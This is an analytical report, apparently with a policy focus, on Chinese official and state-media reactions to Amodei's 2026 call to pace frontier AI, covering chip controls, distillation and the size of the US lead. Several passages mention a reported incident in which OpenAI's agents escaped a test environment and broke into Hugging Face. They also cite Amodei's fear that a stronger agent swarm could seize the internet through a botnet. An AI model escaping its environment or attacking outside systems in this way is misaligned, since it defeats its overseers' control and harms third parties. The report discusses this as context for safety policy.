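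CCTV's version of what he meant is more plausible. At the same briefing, Guo said that China was willing to work with other countries on the cybersecurity risks of the AI era, according to *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026) by the Spanish news agency EFE. The day before the briefing, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had called for a "security barrier" around AI, with closer supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure and military uses. It would have been strange for a spokesperson to treat such fears as scare stories the next day. In Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义*, Zhu Feida of Singapore Management University similarly said that China takes the safety of models seriously but objects when outsiders treat its AI development as a threat.

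Guo also criticised 恶意竞争, which Xinhua translates as "vicious competition". The Chinese text of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative uses the first two characters, 恶意, for "maliciously" obstructing other countries. Guo was still accusing someone of bad intent, but did not say whom or mention chips.

The foreign ministry returned to the subject on 15 September, saying that AI governance needs "true multilateralism" and that individual countries or companies can hardly produce a workable solution on their own. This objection to Amodei's plan is more substantial than the one about threat narratives, because American companies would still be setting the pace for everyone else even if he had left out every measure against China. Washington could also answer it by including more countries, which would not work if the ministry thought the proposal was a trick.

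Some English-language coverage made the official reaction look harsher than it was. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, a report for the technology site The Next Web, wrote that China's commerce ministry had called Amodei's essay "further proof" that Washington was pursuing technological hegemony. The ministry made that remark before the essay existed, and it was about the distillation advisory, not a safety proposal.

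The mistake is understandable. In Global Times' first translation, MOFCOM cited "the relevant US statement" as proof. When the newspaper reused the quotation in its article on Amodei, it wrote only "the statement".

### Xie Feng's "iron curtain"

Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, gave the American magazine Newsweek an interview on 29 September, four days after Xi Jinping ended a state visit to the United States. Newsweek published it on 30 September, though the embassy gives the date as 1 October.

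The interviewer asked Xie whether the two countries were heading for a new arms race or space race, and whether that would worsen AI's threat to human survival. He replied that China and the United States had a special responsibility to fit AI with guardrails and brakes (安护栏, 装刹车), and should not run a race or draw an iron curtain (搞竞赛, 拉铁幕), according to *喊話中美應為AI安護欄* on the Taiwanese news site UDN. The ambassador thus accepted that AI needs brakes, but he didn't say what they would be or whether they included slowing down.

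The "iron curtain" originally meant the barrier around the Soviet bloc, but Xie used it to warn that Washington would be closing itself off. He argued that this would be unsafe, and ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) quotes him calling decoupling, enclosure and self-isolation "the real recipe for risk". His evidence was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-weight model from a Chinese company, whose weights anyone can download, "came to the rescue".

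One rescue does not prove Xie's claim that openness creates no insecurity, because attackers can download the same models. The example also has little to do with chip controls, which restrict what China can buy from America and did not stop Americans from using a Chinese model.

There was better evidence that day for Xie's general point that rivalry gets in the way of safety. UDN reports that on 29 September Trump said he did not plan to work with Xi on governing AI, because American companies might lose their lead if he did. But Xie also described the two governments as already cooperating. They had held the first AI dialogue of the new series in September, planned another for November, and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

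Xie had already used the phrase "iron curtain" in May, before Trump's visit to Beijing, according to Xinhua's *Interactions between heads of state provide irreplaceable strategic guidance for China-U.S. relations*, so it was not a response to Amodei. He used it again on 17 June at a US-China Business Council dinner, where he also said that AI must not "grow wild" (野蛮生长), according to the technology news site TMTPost. In People's Daily on 23 September, he changed the phrase to "silicon curtain" (硅幕).

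### What the officials alleged

| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Main charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Chinese delegation, Geneva | Talks on AI risk | US restrictions suppress China |
| 24 April 2026 | Guo Jiakun, MFA | US claims about stolen AI technology | "Technological coercion" |
| 9 September 2026 | MOFCOM | Distillation advisory | Monopoly, with distillation as the pretext |
| 9 September 2026 | Mao Ning, MFA | Distillation advisory | Unfounded smears |
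| 14 September 2026 | Guo Jiakun, MFA | Call for a slowdown | "Threat narratives" and malicious competition disrupt governance |
| 15 September 2026 | MFA | Debate about a slowdown | One country or company can't solve the problem alone |
| 29 September 2026 | Xie Feng, ambassador | Question about an arms race and human survival | Decoupling is the real risk |

Chinese officials came closest to calling the chip controls containment in two statements, the Geneva protest and MOFCOM's reply on distillation. Neither published version uses 遏制 ("containment"), though MOFCOM's 遏压 ("suppress") is closely related. The Geneva protest is the clearer case because it objected to restrictions already in force. Guo's phrase "technological coercion" could also refer to the controls, but he was answering a complaint about intellectual property.

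China's ministries have complained less often than one might expect that the controls obstruct cooperation on AI risk. This is probably their easiest complaint to defend, since a government has obvious reason to be wary of safety talks with a country that is restricting its access to technology. Xie came closest to making it. Guo made a similar complaint on 14 September, that hostile talk and malicious competition disrupt governance, but he did not blame the controls. The Global Times put the claim that American "hegemony" undermines joint efforts on AI in the subheading of its 2024 report on Geneva, and attributed it to experts.

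In the seven statements, officials never describe a proposal to slow AI down, test models or share incident information as containment. MOFCOM's "pretext" accusation is similar to the containment reading, because both hold that a stated security purpose hides a wish to stay ahead. Anyone who counts measures against distillation as risk reduction, as Amodei more or less does, could therefore say that officials made the strongest claim once. Global Times made it about Amodei's essay within a day.

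Xi's visit to Washington, which began on September 23, can't fully explain the officials' restraint that month, because MOFCOM had threatened countermeasures only two weeks before the visit. MOFCOM was answering three government agencies whose advisory might lead to sanctions, while Guo was answering a question about a businessman's essay that Trump had dismissed the day before. A fierce reply from Guo would have drawn Beijing into an American argument for little benefit. Calling American safety proposals containment would also have been awkward just before joining a dialogue about AI safety.

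Seven statements are a small sample, and all of them predate MOFCOM's warning of 17 November. Spokespeople mostly answer the questions they get, and some officials may privately see American AI safety proposals as containment. Wang Yi's 2020 speech, in which he complained about security as a pretext, suggests that the idea would not be new to them.

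## How did Chinese state media read the 2026 American call to slow AI down?

On 13 September 2026, Global Times made specific claims about what Dario Amodei wanted and why, which readers can check against his essay. China's foreign ministry criticised "threat narratives" the next day without saying whose it meant.

### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He also cites the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. No one was hurt, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

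People have proposed pausing AI since at least 2023. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense then, because researchers would have learned little from models that couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He now thinks that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. By "pacing" he means slowing the growth of capabilities so that this research can keep up, not halting training.

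His plan has three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each company that builds frontier AI gives outside evaluators, such as the American research group METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its competitors.
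2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Amodei concedes that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

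Amodei's requests about China follow from a limit he sets on slowing down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), an article in a newsletter on AI and education, reports his argument that democracies can slow only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is six months. American companies could then spend about six months on extra testing before Chinese companies drew level. On this reasoning, restrictions that slowed China and widened the lead to a year would give American companies a year to be careful.

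Amodei therefore urged Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling, Stan reports. He also wanted action against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres outside China. An export ban alone does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Southeast Asia. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he also called for measures against "unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries" and for a lead "as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists stronger protection against the theft of models among his proposals.

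He also wrote that pacing AI globally will require cooperation with China. Amodei told CBS News on 13 September that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

### The editorial of 13 September

Global Times circulated its editorial on the messaging app WeChat under a headline about America's "tech right". The label is odd for Amodei, since Trump had just dismissed his appeal. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters story, and ABC Color report the editorial's argument in some detail.

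The newspaper said that the essay looks like a rational statement about safety but has a "hidden agenda". As evidence it listed Amodei's requests on chips, distillation and model weights. It accused him of wanting to "strangle" Chinese AI first and then negotiate a slowdown with a bigger lead. The editorial said the motive was to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", uphold Washington's hegemony and exclude China from the global governance of AI. It concluded that this "silent AI Cold War" was short-sighted, because excluding China would make humans more likely to lose control of AI.

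| Global Times' claim | What Amodei wrote | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| He wants to deny China chips and chipmaking machines | He asks Washington not to sell either | Accurate |
| He wants to pursue distillation and stop the theft of weights | He asks for both, and specifies "unauthorized" distillation | Accurate |
| The agenda is hidden | He states openly that he wants to widen the American lead | Wrong |
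| Strangle first, negotiate later | Global coordination is the last step, but the steps need not come strictly in order | Partly accurate |
| The aim is to exclude China from global governance | Global pacing requires cooperation with China | Inferred, and contradicted for the global step |
| The aim is to uphold Washington's hegemony | He wants a large lead, for safety and military reasons | Inferred |
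| No reported comment | Evaluators inside American companies, starting with Anthropic | Omitted |

Global Times could have made a stronger case by dropping the word "hidden", because Amodei had stated the aim publicly. He wrote on his website that his measures, if carried out well, would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly" in the years when he thinks AI will matter most geopolitically. Stating that aim openly doesn't necessarily make it friendlier. Global Times' own reporters quoted the sentence the next day.

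Amodei's limit on slowing down suggests that he wants the lead for the sake of safety and isn't using safety as a cover for it, because without a lead the Americans could not risk waiting. But he also gives a reason for the lead unrelated to slowing down. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he writes that a Chinese lead would put projects associated with the Communist Party "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". Someone who believes this would want to restrict China's chips even if AI never caused an accident, so the newspaper was right that the essay has a second purpose.

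Most of the three-step plan would make sense even if China had no AI, so the safety proposals are not necessarily a cover for containment. American companies would have to slow down and open their training to inspectors, and putting an evaluator in Anthropic's offices does nothing to China. Global Times counted 12 mentions of China in the essay, which NDTV puts at 3,800 words.

The chip ban fits Global Times's accusation better than the other measures it listed. Securing model weights fits worst, because a company that protects its own files from theft deprives China of nothing it had a right to.

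The phrase "regulatory monopolies" has some basis. If rival companies agreed, with the government's approval, on how fast to develop AI, they would be doing something competition law normally forbids, which is probably part of what Amodei means by legal difficulty. But such an agreement would restrain the companies that joined it, while a Chinese developer outside it could go as fast as its chips allowed.

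The claim about Washington's hegemony treats Amodei's essay, which is at most a request for a stricter policy, as government policy. At the time, the Trump administration was more lenient than Amodei wanted. NDTV reports that the administration had held back from tougher action against smuggling through Southeast Asia and from sanctions on Chinese companies over distillation.

The editorial's conclusion is better than the accusations before it. If Chinese developers can't learn from American developers' accidents and test results, they will probably repeat some of the mistakes, and a loss of control in Shenzhen could hurt people everywhere. This is a good argument for sharing safety findings. Global Times used the word "exclude" for the chip ban too, but the argument is much weaker there, because a chip doesn't contain safety knowledge and a developer with fewer chips has less to build a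 dangerous system with.

More troublingly, Bauschard suggested that an overwhelming American lead could give Beijing a reason to act against Taiwan or the American AI effort before the lead became permanent. He also thought Amodei contradicted himself by warning that AI may escape human control while seeming to assume that it will obey the Chinese state. This criticism is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects will risk losing control of AI, and that they will be a military danger even if they keep control.

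### The commercial argument

A day after the editorial, Global Times published a long news report about the essay, with a headline that blamed commercial interests. People's Daily Online republished the report.

Liu Shaoshan, who works on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, gave the most general version of this argument. He said technology companies have strong short-term incentives to portray AI as more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. If people come to believe that AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, they start to see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. The company then gains political importance and a higher valuation, and competitors find it harder to enter the industry.

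Xiao Qian argued more narrowly that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from Chinese models, which are open and compete with its closed models on cost, performance and popularity with developers worldwide.

There is evidence for both versions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that many users were moving from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the commercial motive explains some of Amodei's requests much better than others. A crackdown on distillation would help protect Anthropic from competitors that train on its models' answers and undercut its prices. But few companies about to sell shares would choose to have outside evaluators inside the company reporting incidents, unless they expected investors or governments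 to reward them for it.

The commercial reading also competes with the containment reading. If Amodei is mainly protecting his company, he has nearly as much reason to slow OpenAI as DeepSeek, and his essay is weak evidence of American strategy. Global Times quoted a BBC report in which the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. Palihapitiya was objecting on behalf of everyone outside Anthropic, including other Americans.

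Xiang Ligang connected the two readings by saying that Amodei's position reflects the views of some US officials. The newspaper gave the example of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had said that keeping the American lead in AI was critical. The connection is fair, since Amodei says in the essay that he agrees with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead, but agreeing on one point doesn't mean he works for Bessent.

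Xiang also thought it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. The United States did both with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, when it restricted technology exports and signed arms control treaties, so the two aims aren't strictly contradictory. But Xiang's objection has practical merit, because China would be joining from a weaker position, after measures meant to weaken it, and it's hard to see why Beijing would agree to that.

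The report was more careful with its quotations than the editorial, but it still took some of them out of context. It quoted Amodei as saying that China has "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". He presumably meant among authoritarian countries, because the rest of his argument assumes that the United States is ahead. The report also said that The Atlantic had raised doubts similar to the BBC's, but the lines it quoted described what sceptics would say about the essay. The word "groundless" in the headline came from Xiang. Liu criticised the companies but warned that people should take the long-term risks of AI seriously.

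### China Daily's reply

China Daily was less angry than Global Times, and its main objection was stronger. According to Tom's Hardware, the paper called the essay and the endorsements by Sam Altman and Elon Musk "a coordinated play" to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic.

There is little evidence that the three men coordinated. According to The Indian Express, Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, which suggests that the companies were worrying about the same thing, perhaps after the same incident. The claim about favourable policies is only partly convincing. Some lawmakers wanted new rules, but the president opposed a slowdown, and a company trying to please him would be unlikely to ask for one.

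China Daily then compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list, and added that a global safety framework without China is "not quite global". The remark about the framework is inaccurate, because Amodei's global step does include China. The club comparison fits democratic coordination fairly well, since companies in democratic countries would settle the standards and speed limits, and Beijing would join later to discuss a system that others had designed. Chinese diplomats have objected to such arrangements for years, calling them "exclusive groups", and their objection applies even if everyone acts in good faith.

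Amodei could reply that it is easier to start with companies under similar laws, and that nobody yet knows how to check whether a Chinese developer is keeping to a limit. These are reasonable grounds for starting small, but less persuasive grounds for leaving Chinese experts out while the standards are still undecided. His own remark about the order of the steps would let governments bring those experts in sooner.

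China Daily also argued that the restrictions had failed, pointing to the success of DeepSeek and Kimi K3 at much lower cost. It can consistently complain about the restrictions and mock them, because a hostile policy can also fail. But the more it insists that they don't work, the less reason they give Beijing to stay out of safety talks. The paper itself said that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and welcomed the planned dialogue on AI safety. Tom's Hardware notes that China's own standards and internet regulators accept that AI could go beyond human control.

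### Did the two American camps want the same thing?

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The next day, the Global Times report *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) presented Johnson's disagreement with those calling for a slowdown as superficial. It opens with the view, attributed to Chinese experts, that both positions rest on containing China's AI and preserving American hegemony.

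The experts' own remarks vary more. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry commentator, said that officials want to uphold hegemony and that the companies' talk of slowing down is a way to put pressure on China. He also said that companies whose lead is getting harder to keep want everyone else to slow down. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. Neither they nor the third expert, Zhou Mi, use the word "contain" in the passages Qi quotes.

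Qi's report is right that both camps wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and NDTV said the same of Trump and Amodei. But the camps disagreed about almost everything that would happen inside the United States. Amodei wanted governments to require every frontier company to admit evaluators, while Johnson wanted companies to regulate themselves. If the whole purpose were to hold China back, it would be strange for the camps to argue over whether to slow American companies.

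A theory that explains both "slow down" and "don't slow down" as containment is also hard to test, because no American position on speed could count against it. An American slowdown proposal that came without restrictions on China would be a fairer test, because readers could see whether Global Times still called it containment.

Ma's prediction that "no company will actually slow down" is more useful because events can prove it wrong. The essay gives him some support. The only step Anthropic took on its own was to admit evaluators, who would verify a slowdown but not cause one, and the limits on speed depended on its competitors agreeing. Amodei's change of mind since 2023 fits Ma's suspicion as well as it fits Amodei's explanation, since both the models and the competition had changed.

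Zhou Mi, of a trade research academy in Beijing, said Americans assume others would treat them as they would treat others, so they expect whoever gets ahead to push them down. On his view, the fear of a Chinese lead could be sincere and still harmful, because it splits the supply chain and makes it harder for the major powers to coordinate.

Qi cited the 2026 Stanford AI Index as evidence of American anxiety. The index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. The report ends with the foreign ministry's remark about fear-mongering, which it describes as a response to the "slow down" narrative. After several paragraphs on containment, a reader could easily assume that the ministry had also accused the US of it.

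### Earlier reactions in the Chinese press

The Chinese press had used parts of this argument well before September. In discussing the Geneva talks of May 2024, Global Times, citing experts, complained that American policy got in the way of safety cooperation. The editorial on Amodei made the harsher claim that a safety proposal was itself a tool of that policy.

The commercial argument was at least four months old. On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published a paper on two scenarios for 2028, which asked policymakers to tighten Chinese laboratories' access to compute, disrupt distillation and speed up the adoption of AI in democracies. Six days later *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that the company was essentially protecting its business and that true technology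 companies despise the suppression of foreign competitors. In June the newspaper's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) criticised Anthropic for advising Washington to slow China's development instead of advocating dialogue.

Anthropic's paper of 14 May is probably the best evidence for Global Times' suspicion of Amodei. It asked for restrictions on compute and distillation to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Four months later, Amodei presented similar restrictions as part of a plan to slow down. A Chinese editor who remembered the paper had good reason to doubt that the slowdown was the purpose of the restrictions. In Amodei's defence, he says he became convinced of the need for pacing only over the last few months, so he may now want the same restrictions for a second reason.

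By the end of the summer, state commentators were also paying attention to Amodei personally. On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, opened a piece on Anthropic with his prediction that AI could make the world "stunningly beautiful".

The US government's treatment of Anthropic makes it harder to see the two as partners. On 12 June, the day after Amodei published another policy essay, the Commerce Department required the company to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The order covered all foreign nationals, including those of American allies, and the department cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation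 of AI*. The American think tank describes a public dispute between the company and the government. It also mentions a report that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, which a Chinese reader would find harder to dismiss.

The suspension cut off Canadians along with everyone else, so it was not a containment measure in any narrow sense. Chinese companies may have lost less than most, since several American developers' terms already restricted them. But the suspension showed foreign customers that Washington could switch off an American model at short notice, which helps the Chinese case for open models.

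The closest precedent for September is a Global Times column from June, after Anthropic published its report on recursive self-improvement and called for a global mechanism to slow or even pause frontier development. The headline of Chen Jing (2026), *AI巨头喊"刹车"，小心被算计*, warned readers to beware of being schemed against when AI giants shout "brakes". Chen noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing three days before the report, at a valuation of 965 billion dollars, and doubted that the timing was a coincidence. He already suspected a trap, even though the American proposal, as he described it, was for worldwide coordination and had no chip ban attached.

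Chen also dismissed the danger itself, calling recursive self-improvement speculation and fears for human survival absurd. He cited the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that language models are only "statistical machines". Three months later, an editorial in the same newspaper warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Chen was a guest columnist and didn't have to agree with the editorial board. But readers get little idea of how dangerous the newspaper thinks AI is when it publishes a dismissal of the danger in response to an American call for a slowdown, then cites that danger to object to China's exclusion.

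## Would American safety proposals preserve a US lead?

When Chen Jing warned Global Times readers in June about AI giants shouting "brakes", the American proposal he described was for a worldwide slowdown with no chip ban attached. His suspicion has a logic that one can check without knowing anybody's motives. As an argument it runs:

- The United States leads China in frontier AI.
- The proposal restrains China at least as much as it restrains the United States.
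- The chip controls stay in force meanwhile.
- So the proposal keeps the American lead, or widens it.

This version of the argument combines points that Chinese newspapers and scholars mostly make separately, and it leaves out intent. A proposal could preserve a US lead even if nobody designed it to, but it would count as containment in the official Chinese sense only if that was its purpose.

### How large is the lead?

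Almost every broad measure puts the best American models ahead of the best Chinese ones, but estimates of the gap range from a couple of weeks to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index, and every model at the top of it since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran tests in April 2026 and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

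On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US led China by six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). After the release, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China "has caught up in frontier AI". The headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

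A figure that small probably comes from comparing release dates. The newsletter writer scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had come out only 49 days earlier. But release dates are a poor guide when companies hold back their strongest models. Anthropic had given its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April, months before the public could use anything like it. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, and his median guess was six. He added that the months were "denser now", meaning that a six-month lag covers more progress than it used to. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks, which matter most to the safety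 debate.

The gap looks even smaller in percentages. The 2.7 percent gap in the Stanford AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) summarised as near parity, came from Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. On 5 October the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). It used a single test, LiveBench, on which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, and the firm's analyst warned that such rankings shift. Small differences in score can also reflect large differences in ability when the leading models all score near a test's maximum.

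By late November the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models, which include most Chinese models, and suggests the gap could now be nine months. The nine-month figure is a projection based on tighter rules for renting chips, better defences against distillation and new American releases. Epoch measured a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3, a leading Chinese model, and Claude Opus 5.5. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives six and a half months.

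The premise that the United States leads holds, and the best-supported estimate of its lead is six or seven months. Fudan professor Cai Cuihong also accepts that it leads. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, she notes that Kimi K3's own technical report says the model lags the strongest American systems.

Chinese state newspapers prefer the smaller estimates of the US lead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported the 3 percent gap as the smallest on record. But if 3 percent were the right measure, a simultaneous stop would leave China almost level with the United States, so Beijing should want a stop more than Washington does.

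### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a leader is 6 units of capability ahead of a follower, and each gains 1 unit a month if nobody interferes. The numbers are made up and serve only to show which kinds of restraint preserve a lead.

| What happens | Leader's monthly gain | Follower's monthly gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stop at once | 0 | 0 | Stays at 6 |
| Both halve their pace | 0.5 | 0.5 | Stays at 6 |
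| Common ceiling at the leader's present level | 0 | 1, up to the ceiling | Closes in 6 months |
| Only the leader halves its pace | 0.5 | 1 | Closes in 12 months |
| Leader halves its pace, controls cut the follower to a quarter | 0.5 | 0.25 | 9 after 12 months |

If all countries slowed down equally, the US would keep its lead even without chip controls. The controls are needed only to conclude that the lead would widen. Chen was therefore right that a worldwide slowdown could favour the Americans without a ban.

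An even slowdown is also slightly worse for the follower than the table suggests. If both sides halve their pace, the follower needs 12 months instead of six to reach the leader's current level, and if both stop, it never gets there. A Chinese official who wants those capabilities for hospitals or the army loses something even though the gap is unchanged. The leader gives up progress too.

A common ceiling on capability would narrow the US lead. If every company had to stop at a certain level until it could show that its models were safe, American companies would reach that level first and wait there while Chinese companies caught up. This makes a ceiling the obvious starting point for a safety rule meant to appeal to Beijing, but it would also make the rule hard to sell in Washington.

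Real proposals fit different cases among these. An incident channel, an exchange of testing methods or a rule about nuclear weapons does not change either country's pace, so it does not affect the gap. The premise that the proposal restrains China at least as much as the United States is only trivially true here, because neither country slows down. The worldwide mechanism that Anthropic called for in June resembles the even slowdown. Amodei's September package resembles the last row, because it combines slower American development with restrictions on Chinese access to chips and American models.

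Amodei's evaluators and speed limits would apply only to companies in democratic countries, at least at first, while his export restrictions would constrain only Chinese companies. Whether the package restrains China more depends on how strict each half is, and the halves are not equally likely to be adopted. Washington can tighten export rules by itself and did so in November 2026, but it had not limited the speed of any American company. If the leader in the illustration keeps its full pace while controls hold the follower to a quarter, the gap after a year is 15. That could happen if the government adopted only the export restrictions, which it already favored, and what remained of Amodei's plan would not be a safety proposal.

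### Have the controls slowed China that much?

The record since 2022 does not support the assumption that Chinese progress would slow to a quarter of the normal pace. At that rate, the Chinese lag would have grown by about nine months every year. Epoch instead found that it ranged from four to 14 months and averaged seven, so Chinese developers have advanced at close to the American speed for most of the time the controls have existed.

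Chinese developers have narrowed the US lead partly with American help. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone. It cites one estimate that distillation closes roughly half the gap between Chinese and American models. Renting chips abroad also helps. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, each with a suitcase of hard drives containing training data for about 300 servers they had rented there, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months.

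American policy targeted these routes in the autumn of 2026. The Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware describes spare capacity in Asian data centres that previously served Chinese customers. If the crackdowns on renting and distillation both work, a gap of six or seven months could widen towards 13. The premise that controls stay in force is therefore true, and they were becoming more effective at about the time the two governments started their new AI talks.

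Cai doubts that the squeeze will last. She says Kimi K3 has come close enough to the frontier to show that years of restrictions have failed to hold Chinese models back. But she is cautious about the popular claim that pressure makes China stronger, and considers such a "forcing effect" possible but not automatic. In her account, costs rise first, substitutes come in the medium term, and a real jump in capability comes only after a long process, if at all. Pressure could also entrench the gap if companies merely duplicate one another's work.

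Anthropic's May 2026 paper on competition with China, *2028*, makes the opposite case. It says that executives at top Chinese laboratories name scarce compute as a chief constraint, and quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". The quotation is good evidence because the executive had no reason to exaggerate the effect of the American rules. It is also consistent with Cai's remarks, since controls can greatly raise a talented company's costs without stopping it from following a few months behind.

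### American statements that support the charge

Scott Bessent's remarks to CNBC on 14 May 2026, during the Beijing summit, support the Chinese argument. He said the US and China could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead", and that he did not think the same discussions would be taking place if China were as far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). The Reuters report of the interview, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026), adds that Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said the US lead was the reason for Beijing's interest in guardrails. He also wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world".

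Bessent's remarks support only part of the charge. He was saying that the US lead makes the talks possible, not that the talks exist to preserve it. The protocol he had in mind was meant to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, so it would not have slowed either government. But a Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that Washington would lose interest in talking if the gap closed, and would therefore try to keep its lead during the talks. His remark about values gives more support to an older complaint, that others write the rules and China is expected to follow them.

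In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

Trump, however, regarded safety rules as a threat to the US lead. When he and Xi agreed on the AI alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His reluctance would be odd if guardrails were a way to hold China back.

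Anthropic's May paper is the most explicit of the American statements. The company wants the United States and its allies to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. It warns that otherwise Chinese developers will be only a few months behind in 2028, and will sell cheap models around the world and help the Communist Party repress people and attack foreign networks. It expects the larger lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

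Anthropic was open about wanting a US lead for several purposes. Safety was one of them, but so was leverage over trade, which has nothing to do with AI accidents. A reader in Beijing would find it hard to separate the safety purpose from the others.

### The Chinese scholars' case

Chinese academics have made the argument more carefully than the newspapers. Researchers at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance analysed Bessent's interviews under the heading "Leadership Enables Dialogue". They found that he treated American leadership as the condition for talks, aimed the safety protocol at non-state actors rather than governments, and hoped to build American values into global norms. On this reading, Washington could also use a bilateral dialogue about dangerous models as a template elsewhere, for example to influence regulation in Europe.

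The Fudan researchers call the chip issue the most consequential and "readily verifiable" test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. They are right that chip licensing decisions are easy to observe, but these decisions are less clearly a test of sincerity about safety. A government can honestly fear runaway AI and still refuse to arm a military rival, much as the United States would not have sold the Soviet Union bomb parts to prove its sincerity about arms control. Licensing decisions do show how much commercial and military advantage Washington will give up for cooperation.

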